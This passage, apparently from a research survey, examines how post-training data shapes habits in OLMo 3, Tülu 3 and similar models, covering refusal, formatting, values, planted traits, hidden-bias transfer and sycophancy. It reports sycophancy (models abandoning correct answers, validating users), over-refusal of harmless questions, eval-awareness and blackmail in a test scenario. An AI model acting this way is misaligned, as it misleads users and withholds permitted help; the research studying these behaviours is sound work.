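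Narrow behaviors were harder to fix. The prompt-based search correctly predicted that DPO would increase four of them in Llama 3.1 8B: praise for dubious physics ideas, an odd kind of fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented links in answers about sensitive topics. Even the best fix produced a statistically significant reduction only in the invented links.

Writing the fan fiction also counts as a change in refusal, because the chosen responses write the story and the rejected ones decline. Ai2 uses it as an example of a behavior that few researchers would think to test for. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to find and remove matching pairs, but DPO still made the model more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behavior during SFT and that other,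 related preference pairs strengthened it. If so, searching only the preference pairs would miss the main source of the behavior.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted behaviors whose source they knew. They altered 5% of the SFT and DPO prompts so that the responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All four fixes they tried greatly reduced these mentions. But removing individual tokens worked less well for broader traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on a few particular words. Formatting was also hard to target precisely, because suppressing one feature, such as bold text, often reduced emojis and tables too.

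### Where do OLMo 3's values come from?

Refusal also explains much of the change in a model's measured values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked OLMo 3 7B Instruct through post-training and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the same study, describes 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value each answer favored. A Bradley-Terry model used these judgments to give each value a score, so that value $i$ beats value $j$ with probability $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$.

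The scores changed little during reinforcement learning. The longer account suggests this is because the stage used only verifiable rewards, but Ettinger and colleagues report that a language model also scored open-ended chat, so that can't be the whole explanation.

To predict the changes from DPO, the study took a direction $\mathbf{v}_k$ in the SFT model's activations for each value and computed

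$$\widehat{\Delta s}_k = \mathbf{v}_k\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[a(x_j,y_j^+) - a(x_j,y_j^-)\big].$$

The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Averaging over just 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. This suggests that the signal is spread across many pairs, so removing a small group of them may have little effect.

However, the prediction may capture little more than a drop in OLMo's refusals. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the value change during DPO to this drop, and many of the 265 values rise or fall with refusal. Predicting that drop correctly can therefore put many values in roughly the right order. A modified test, with questions and model answers chosen to avoid refusals, weakened the link between values and refusal but didn't eliminate it.

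Some further training runs support the predictions. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, the researchers trained one model on 16,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs with their labels swapped. The swapped pairs strengthened values associated with refusal and produced larger, more predictable changes than the original pairs did. The activation differences are equally large in both runs, so their size can't explain why the swapped pairs changed the model more. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* concludes that it is easier to make this SFT model safer than to reverse its existing training. In another run, training only on the less safe half of a helpfulness dataset made the model less safe than training on all of it. These runs confirm the effects of training on selected data, but they don't show what OLMo 3 would have learned without that data.

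The predictions also failed for Anthropic's harmlessness data. The chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, yet training on these pairs made OLMo less safe, probably because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what OLMo would have written. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026) similarly reports that after DPO, OLMo 3 was less likely to mention that it might be under evaluation, although the chosen responses mentioned this more often than the rejected ones.

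Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate models to follow each of 49 values and measured the effect on 66 values. They used four base models, including OLMo 3 7B and 32B, and trained each with both SFT and DPO. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for text descriptions of the values and a ceiling of about 0.89. The tasks differ, so the 0.45 isn't directly comparable with the 0.741, but it suggests that predicting how one value affects another is harder than predicting a general decline in refusal.

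Even accurate scores for individual pairs don't fully explain the change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives the example of OLMo 3, which learned to affirm users' delusions during DPO. The highest-scoring pair favored compliance, as expected, but the lowest-scoring pair favored refusal, and the scores don't explain why the pairs favoring compliance had the greater effect. Retraining OLMo 2 without the top 30,000 pairs confirmed that they helped make the model more compliant, but it didn't show why other pairs that rewarded refusal failed to prevent the change.

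## Can refusals and other habits be traced to supervised examples?

OLMo 3 becomes more likely to refuse during SFT, and DPO then partly reverses this. Rosser and Lee tried to find the SFT examples behind refusal and six other habits, remove them and retrain. This worked for refusal. For most of the other habits, removing the highest-ranked examples did no better than removing the same number at random, whichever ranking they used. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) had more success with Tülu 3, tracing several odd habits to patterns in particular datasets and weakening two of the habits by editing the data.

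### A small version of OLMo 3's SFT run

The full SFT run of OLMo 3 7B Think uses more than two million examples, which makes it too large to repeat dozens of times on a small budget. Rosser and Lee therefore built a "speed-run" version. They started from the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint from after mid-training, before any SFT, and trained rank-64 LoRA matrices in the attention and multilayer perceptron blocks of all 32 layers. For data, they dropped all examples longer than 8,192 tokens from Dolci-Think-SFT, then sampled about 25,000 of the rest, roughly 1% of the full dataset, keeping the original balance of categories.

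They looked for behaviors that set the SFT model apart from the mid-trained one, partly by questioning the models and partly with SURF, a search tool from Murray and colleagues. They settled on seven:

- using bold text and other markdown
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
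- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The researchers wrote 100 test questions and a rubric for each behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. The researchers then ranked all 25,000 training examples in four ways.

EK-FAC, the gradient method, took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs. For the probe, OLMo 3 32B wrote responses that strongly showed or strongly avoided each behavior, and a logistic regression found the direction that best separates their activations. An example's score is its average activation along that direction. The activation method adapts the approach Goodfire used on preference pairs. An SFT example has no rejected response to subtract, so the method compares the activations of two models on the same text:

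$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\big[h_{\text{SFT}}(x) - h_{\text{mid}}(x)\big].$$

Here $h(x)$ is a model's average activation on the text $x$, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction in which SFT moved the activations on prompts that bring out the behavior.

For the fourth ranking, Gemini 3 Flash read every example and scored it from −5 to 5. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference, hedging or going along with a false premise. Those signals are obviously related to presenting both sides of a question, but barely related to using bold text.

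### Only refusal responded to filtering

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of each ranking (2,500 examples) and, in a second round, the top 25%. Each time, they retrained from the mid-trained model and compared the result with random removal. At 10%, targeted removal clearly did better than random removal only for refusal.

In one apparent exception, removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks seemed to reduce that habit. But the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behavior. This training run had produced a poor assistant, so the drop is weak evidence that the removed examples caused the habit.

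Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. This failure was surprising because only about 50 examples (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and only about 300 contain the word "feeling" at all. For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data in the order of the judge's ranking. The habit declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

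For refusal, the probe and the judge found the most useful examples, and the probe needed far less compute. Training on coding problems alone produced no refusals. When the researchers added the top 25% of examples from either ranking, refusal returned, and at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%. A run with the same number of random examples added would make a useful comparison, since a random quarter of the data also contains many refusals.

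### Could the rankings find anything?

If all four rankings were poor, we could learn nothing about the habits from the failures. Rosser and Lee therefore tested the rankings on the financial-advice mixture described earlier, where they knew which half caused the misaligned behavior. They used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Removal by | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
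|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation difference | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method all passed. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. EK-FAC also left fewer risky examples than the activation method but twice as much misalignment, so the examples it missed may have been especially effective at causing misalignment. With one model per row, chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

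This test was much easier than the one on Dolci because half the mixture was harmful, all the harmful examples came from one dataset about one subject, and each method could remove as many examples as there were harmful ones. The test shows that three of the methods can find a distinct block of bad data, but not that they could find a habit's sources if those were mild, varied and spread over most of the training set.

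### Did SFT teach these habits or bring them out?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the failures. The first is that nearly every SFT example contributes slightly to a habit, so removing a particular group of examples would not remove it. The second, which they lean toward, is that the mid-trained model already has the habit as part of an assistant character that almost any SFT data brings out.

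A model trained only on coding problems and another trained only on reasoning and science problems still developed general habits, such as presenting both sides and leaning liberal. The habits of using bold text and offering validation were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

The researchers also tried to measure what the mid-trained model could already do. This is difficult because the model often loses track of the question, and in a separate rating, only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers. They therefore either made it begin its reasoning with "Okay," (a common opening) or counted only its usable answers. For some habits, this closed the whole gap between it and the SFT model. A gap remained for bold text, validation and refusal, and the "Okay," opening had no effect on refusal.

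In a third check, they cut off answers by Ai2's SFT model just before a habit would have appeared, then had both the SFT model and the mid-trained model continue from there. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits. The exceptions were validation and refusal, which SFT seemed to have taught.

| Habit | Mid-trained model after the adjustments | Coding-only training | Removing the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
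| Refusal | Gap remains | No increase | Better than random |
| Validating feelings | Gap remains | Weaker | No better than random |
| Bold text | Gap remains | Weaker | No better than random |
| Other four | Gap shrinks, in some cases to nothing | Appears | No better than random |

Mid-training is a plausible source because its instruction data included the Tülu 3 examples that Ai2 used to build part of Dolci. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety lab, made the same point in a comment on the post. He added that Nathan Lambert, who formerly led post-training for OLMo, had told him that the distinction between mid-training and SFT is becoming less clear.

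Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some tests on the pretrained model from before mid-training. That model gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time. After four times as much training as the speed run, it behaved like a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validation, and coding-only training reproduced less of the full model's behavior. Both changes would be expected if mid-training had supplied part of the habits. But the models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants in general, which again makes the reductions hard to interpret. The habits that appeared without mid-training must have come from SFT or pretraining text, so mid-training can't be their only source.

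### A habit can survive filtering even if SFT taught it

If removing examples doesn't change a behavior, that alone doesn't favor the second explanation. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a case in which the SFT responses clearly mattered, yet removing the obvious ones had almost no effect.

The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 OLMo 3 prompts. One run used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used OLMo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The model doubted that the current year is 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario only when it was trained on the Gemini responses. Both runs used the same base model and prompts, so the difference came from the responses.

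They then edited the responses to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts for which either model's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail it was the 540 prompts for which either response involved role-play. Each group went through three tests:

1. With Gemini's responses for the group and OLMo's for all other prompts, the trait appeared.
2. With OLMo's responses for the group and Gemini's for all other prompts, the trait disappeared.
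3. With the group deleted and Gemini's responses for all other prompts, the trait remained almost as strong.

The second and third tests both remove every Gemini response about dates, but in the second the model also trains on hundreds of responses that handle dates normally. The remaining Gemini responses may carry a milder form of the trait, which the model learns when nothing contradicts it. As with preference pairs, a successful swap doesn't prove that the replaced responses were the trait's only source.

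Google DeepMind argues that attribution methods in general are poorly suited to such traits because removing a few examples changes nothing, as with the 5,000 redundant examples described earlier. But the experiment was on Gemini, and the team's earlier update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, cautions against extending its findings to other model families. That update attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together, without RL.

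The coding-only result for OLMo 3 favors the explanation that the mid-trained model already had the habits, but only if the coding responses don't show those habits too. QwQ and DeepSeek also wrote responses for that training set, so the code explanations may reflect their style. To help settle the question, researchers could have a model that rarely presents both sides answer the same coding problems, then train on those answers. If the habit of presenting both sides still appeared, it would more likely have been in the mid-trained model already.

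### Can a bias be present in a dataset but invisible in each example?

In some datasets, a habit is demonstrably spread over the whole dataset, so a search that finds no specific examples behind it has not necessarily failed. In phantom transfer, a model with a hidden preference, say for Catholicism, writes short answers to unrelated questions. Researchers delete every answer that mentions the subject, and a second model trained on the rest still picks up the preference.

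One of the researchers behind that work commented that the OLMo results might have the same cause. Under this explanation, the data makes the model more likely to adopt a certain persona, which has a liking for Catholicism or for bold text. Filters miss the clues to the persona because they are spread through the text in forms that people can't read. A researcher who worked on the OLMo post suspected a simpler cause, at least for phantom transfer, which is that every answer may favor Catholicism slightly, in a way a real expert could notice.

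Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found evidence of such slight effects. They turned each answer into a vector with a standard text encoder, subtracted the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They looked up the 20 terms closest to this average. When the unbiased answers came from a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, a term related to the hidden bias was among the 20 for 97% of the datasets, with a false alarm rate of 7%. When they came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

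This can work when filters fail because averaging many answers reduces random variation. Suppose the bias shifts each answer by a tenth of the ordinary variation between answers. A filter that scores single answers would rank a biased one above an unbiased one only 53% of the time. The average of 10,000 answers varies only a hundredth as much as a single answer, so the same shift is ten times as large as that variation.

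This supports the view that the signal is related to meaning and belongs to the dataset as a whole. It doesn't show that OLMo 3 learned to present both sides in this way, because every answer in these datasets came from a model with the same single bias, while Dolci combines many sources. The method also detects a subject but not whether the text supports or opposes it.

### How far can a small run be trusted?

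Rosser and Lee tried one edit that needs no ranking. Bold text is visibly marked with double asterisks, so they deleted these from the training data and retrained the model. The share of answers with bold text did not fall.

This result is also the most disputed. A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that deleting the markers from the right data does help, and that the original test had edited only coding examples, whereas the post says it stripped every marker from the training data. The commenter also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with the original figures of 29% before SFT and 96% after. Different test questions or the use of a chat template might explain the gap, and the commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. If 69% is nearer the truth, SFT added much less bold text than it seemed to, and cleaning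 the SFT data would prevent less of it.

Another commenter called the post's title misleading, and a reply agreed that the findings don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

The speed run is also a limited stand-in for OLMo's SFT. Only 49% of its answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for Ai2's SFT model. The full run uses about 90 times as many examples and changes all the weights. A short LoRA run can teach less that is new, so it may mostly bring out what the mid-trained model can already do. If so, the preference for the second explanation would be partly due to the setup. In the full run, many examples could directly teach habits that look like by-products of becoming an assistant in a small run.

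LoRA can affect which habits a model picks up from unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait, such as a liking for an animal, from another model's unrelated outputs, such as lists of numbers. The effect grew and then shrank as LoRA rank increased, and it often vanished when the test context differed from the training context. The SFT data for OLMo 3 comes from models of other families, so classic subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation here. The dependence on rank is still a reason to repeat the filtering tests at several ranks and with full fine-tuning.

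### Tracing misplaced habits in Tülu 3

Murray and colleagues began with behavior that is acceptable in one context but appears in another, such as answering a question about language with code. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each with its own purpose. A dataset can have accidental patterns, such as unusually formal wording in its coding questions, and a model may learn to treat these as cues for how to respond.

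SURF finds such failures without access to the model's weights. A researcher describes an unwanted behavior, and a language model writes several hundred prompts, each combining up to five attributes drawn from the Tülu 3 data, such as "asks for a yes or no answer". A judge scores the replies from 0 to 100. In the next round, SURF picks attributes from the highest-scoring prompts more often. Within 20 rounds, the search usually settles on prompts that bring out the behavior.

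TURF then looks for the cause in the SFT data. It relies on written descriptions of the examples and computes no gradients:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. TURF groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.
2. For the failed answer, one judge describes the response without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which does know, picks the descriptions most responsible for the failure.
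3. TURF finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are most similar to each of these.
4. It counts which clusters occur most often among the prompts of those training examples.
5. Of the attributes of the failed prompt, it names the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

In one case, Tülu 3 answered a language question with code when the question contained elaborate words. The fault was described as the response providing extensive code examples. Among the 1,000 matches, TURF counted 831 hits for the cluster of prompts with highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. A word search also linked elaborate vocabulary to code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca.

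The 831 hits show that formal wording is common where the responses contain code, but it could be just as common in the rest of the dataset. The 85% figure shows that code usually follows when "elucidate" appears, and that association is the one that could mislead a model. TURF's count isn't compared with the rest of the dataset, so a high count needs a check of this kind, and even then it shows only a correlation.

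Murray and colleagues retrained models for two cases. The first concerns CoCoNot, one of the Tülu 3 safety and noncompliance datasets. In about 250 of its roughly 11,000 prompts, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in questions of the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not.

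The researchers varied how many of these 250 corrections the training data contained, and how many counterexamples they added in which the assistant accepts a true invention. Removing corrections or adding counterexamples made the model reject fewer true facts. Every version still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also reduced the rejection of true facts, so other examples of pushing back had contributed. The 250 corrections make up less than 0.03% of the SFT data, whereas Rosser and Lee removed 10% with little effect.

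The second case is a verbal tic in Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show the pattern, and 93% of the responses to prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 contain the phrase. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from all of these examples, the model trained on the edited data never used it. When they mixed edited and unedited examples, the phrase appeared more often as the share of unedited examples increased.

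The evidence for other cases is weaker. A few responses in the SFT data decline to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about that phone. Those few examples may cause the over-refusal, but the evidence is a keyword search without retraining. NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, often uses LaTeX in its prompts and the Python library SymPy in its responses. Adding LaTeX to other problems made Tülu 3 use SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it can't run the library and invents the results.

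The retraining tests covered only SFT, while SURF and TURF examined the finished model. In Ai2's own checkpoints, DPO and RLVR strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The published cases are ones where the search found a convincing explanation, so they don't show how often it would fail.

### Where does stated confidence come from?

Models also learn to state how sure they are. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training examples about the subject of a question or on examples that merely talk about confidence. They had OLMo and Tülu 3 models answer 4,817 factual questions and, after each answer, give the probability that it was correct.

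TracVC combines a word search with gradients. For each question, BM25 retrieves one set of ten training examples that share words with the question and answer, and a second set of ten that share words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. TracVC then uses cosine similarity to compare each example's gradient with the gradient of the whole exchange. The score is the number of comparisons in which the first set has the higher similarity, divided by the number in which the second set does.

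On post-training data, the score was 0.80 for OLMo 2 13B, 1.72 for OLMo 2 7B and 1.22 for the original OLMo 7B, which means the examples about the subject won 44%, 63% and 55% of the comparisons, respectively. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the 13B model may have learned to sound confident without basing its confidence on information about the subject.

The method gives only limited support for this. It uses gradients with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a token's input vector receives a gradient only if the token occurs in the text, so the comparison covers only tokens that both texts contain. Leaving the stated probability out of the exchange barely changes the scores, from 0.80 to 0.75 for the 13B model and from 1.72 to 1.77 for OLMo 2 7B. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but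 it could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the wording of the question, the answer and the request, and depend little on the confidence the model expressed.

The scores also cover only the 20 examples that the word search retrieved for each question from each body of training data. An example with different wording could have mattered more. For pretraining data, the search used an index of Dolma v1.7, an older corpus than the one Ai2 assembled for OLMo 2. The scores rank the retrieved examples but don't establish that they made the model confident, because nobody removed any of them and retrained the model.

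### Why are narrow triggers and refusals easier to trace?

Whether a habit can be traced to particular examples may depend partly on how many examples affect it. Few other examples in the Tülu 3 data use the format of the invention questions, so 250 examples can determine how the model responds to that format. Formatting, by contrast, appears in every response. Refusals fall between the two because harmful requests take many forms but are absent from most of the training data. OLMo 3 did not learn to refuse from coding problems, and removing the safety datasets from Tülu 3 lowered its safety score by 18 points.

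The effect of deleting a habit from the SFT data also depends on the starting model. Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's training data, and it disappeared from the model's answers; the model had no tendency to say it without those examples. Rosser and Lee deleted bold markers from OLMo 3's data, but the model kept using bold text, as it had before SFT (at a rate of either 29% or 69%).

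The two groups also measured habits differently. To measure a trigger, Murray and colleagues compare answers to the same questions with and without it:

$$\text{effect} = \text{rate}(\text{prompts with the trigger}) - \text{rate}(\text{same prompts without it}).$$

If a retrained model is a worse assistant, both rates may drop while the difference between them stays the same. The scores Rosser and Lee used have no such comparison, so they rise as the model becomes a better assistant and fall when training goes badly. That may hide a real effect of filtering on general style.

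Validating feelings doesn't fit this account well. The phrase is rare in the training data and SFT appears to have taught it, yet filtering failed to remove the habit even when training started from the mid-trained model. Supportive responses without the word "valid" may be enough to produce it, much as the remaining Gemini responses were enough to sustain date confusion. This could be tested by rewriting the roughly 300 responses that mention feelings so that they offer practical help without validation, and comparing the result with deleting them. If only rewriting removed the habit, it would depend on more SFT data than a filter can find.

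## Which training stage and which data make models sycophantic?

An assistant that tells every user their feelings are valid, whatever the user has done, is sycophantic. In the open models, the training stage responsible depends on the kind of sycophancy. Much of the flattery and agreement with users' opinions is in place by the end of SFT. Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy, because people and reward models tend to favor responses that agree with the user. DPO, a preference-training method, more than doubled how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when a user merely objects, but made this less common in Tülu 3.

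### Why preference training became the main suspect

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed that people and preference models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. A model trained to win approval would therefore learn to agree with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) observes that many later papers repeated this explanation without testing the training stages before preference training.

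Some early evidence suggested that sycophancy begins in pretraining. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

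### Three kinds of sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues tested the stage checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The questions cover school mathematics and medicine. Each rebuttal argues for a particular wrong answer, with support ranging from a bare assertion to an invented journal article.
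- **The Perez opinion tests** measure how often a model sides with a user who has described their own views on politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored those views would score about 50%.
- **ELEPHANT** measures social sycophancy in personal advice. A language-model judge checks whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Some of the questions are Reddit posts whose readers decided that the poster was in the wrong.

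| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
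| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

These ratios understate how much the later stages matter on the opinion tests, because a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above 50% after SFT and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83% of the post-DPO level, not 92%. By the same measure, OLMo 3 had reached only 68% of its final opinion sycophancy after SFT.

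Most of that remaining increase in OLMo 3 came from reinforcement learning, which raised the score from 81.8% to 93.5%. The language model that scored responses to open-ended chat prompts in that stage might have rewarded agreement, but nobody has tested this by repeating the stage without those prompts.

OLMo 3's responses also changed in ways that the averages don't show. On the Reddit posts, DPO raised validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and indirectness from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered acceptance of the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes validation but not indirectness or acceptance of framing.

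### Can base models be compared with assistants?

Base-model scores are much less certain. On ELEPHANT, only 15 to 48% of the base models' responses were coherent and addressed the user's situation. Counting only those responses raised the OLMo 3 base model's validation score on general advice questions from 26.4% to 47.1%. When Yang and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on the Reddit posts, each model gave almost the same answer whatever the post said: OLMo 3's base model excused 99.7% of the posters and SmolLM3's excused 0.2%.

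SycEval has a different problem, because a base model may change its answer after any follow-up message. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote the assistant's first answer and compared the effect of an objection with that of a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned that answer after the neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46. SycEval has no such comparison, so part of the base model's 78.4% may reflect instability rather than sycophancy.

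Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested wrong answer or wrongly labeled examples. The OLMo 2 7B base model switched from the correct answer to the suggested one 280 times, compared with about 7,150 times for the Instruct model. Three of the other four base models switched even fewer times, but the Qwen 2.5 base model switched more times than its assistant version. These are counts, not rates, and a base model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer chances to switch.

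Yao and colleagues argue that such comparisons mix up how much a suggestion moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities for the options before a suggestion and $p_s$ its probabilities afterwards. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ the suggested one, they define

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}.$$

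The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested one 0.2, a gap of 0.9. An assistant with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 has a gap of 4.6. If both get a push of 1.5, only the base model can switch.

They measured both quantities in OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and three other model lines. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this order and made the models' leads 2 to 20 times as large. A model may therefore switch less often after post-training because it has become firmer, even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

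The result was different in conversations where the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base, though OLMo 2's base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter. Tülu 3 gave in most after SFT and less after DPO, while OLMo 2 gave in more at each stage.

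### Why DPO made OLMo 3 give in more

The strongest evidence that preference data can cause sycophancy comes from retraining. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly at first. They then challenged each answer, either without offering an alternative or by naming a wrong option:

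| Checkpoint | Gives in to a bare challenge | Gives in when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

This probably explains part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and after SFT, OLMo 3 was already so sycophantic on such rebuttals that it had little room to become more so. Sycophancy increased during DPO when the user objected without suggesting an answer.

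OLMo 3's preference data has two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one, called delta learning, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on different versions of this data:

| Further training | Gives in to a bare challenge |
|---|---|
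| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with swapped labels | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The swapped labels also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, largely because it often failed to give an answer within the length limit.

Blank and colleagues then had other pairs of models write the responses. The log ratio of the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, predicted the trained model's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76. The ratio's log is 3.1 for the original Qwen pair, whose rates are 13.6% and 0.6%. Larger models usually gave in more, so the trained model might have been picking up some other trait that comes with size. The OLMo 2 models help separate the two explanations, because the 32B model gives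 in less often than the 7B one. Training toward the 32B model's responses produced a rate of 11.9%, and training toward the 7B model's produced 17.9%. These results fit an effect of sycophancy rather than size, but they come from only one run in each direction.

DPO can lower or raise Tülu 3's sycophancy rate, depending on which models write the responses in the preference data. With the original data, the rate fell to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, it rose to 27.0%.

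The OLMo 3 pairs don't visibly reward agreement either. Only 11 of them include a user's factual correction, and none of those rewards the model for giving in. Chosen responses also endorsed the user's view about as often as rejected ones, as rated by a language-model judge. The usual account, in which raters reward agreeable answers, therefore doesn't explain this case well.

Blank and colleagues tried to find the responsible pairs with Goodfire's activation probe, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs barely helped. They conclude that the signal is spread through the data. Their own results with random subsets show that this removal test was too weak to judge the ranking:

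| Random delta-learning pairs used for DPO | Gives in to a bare challenge |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |

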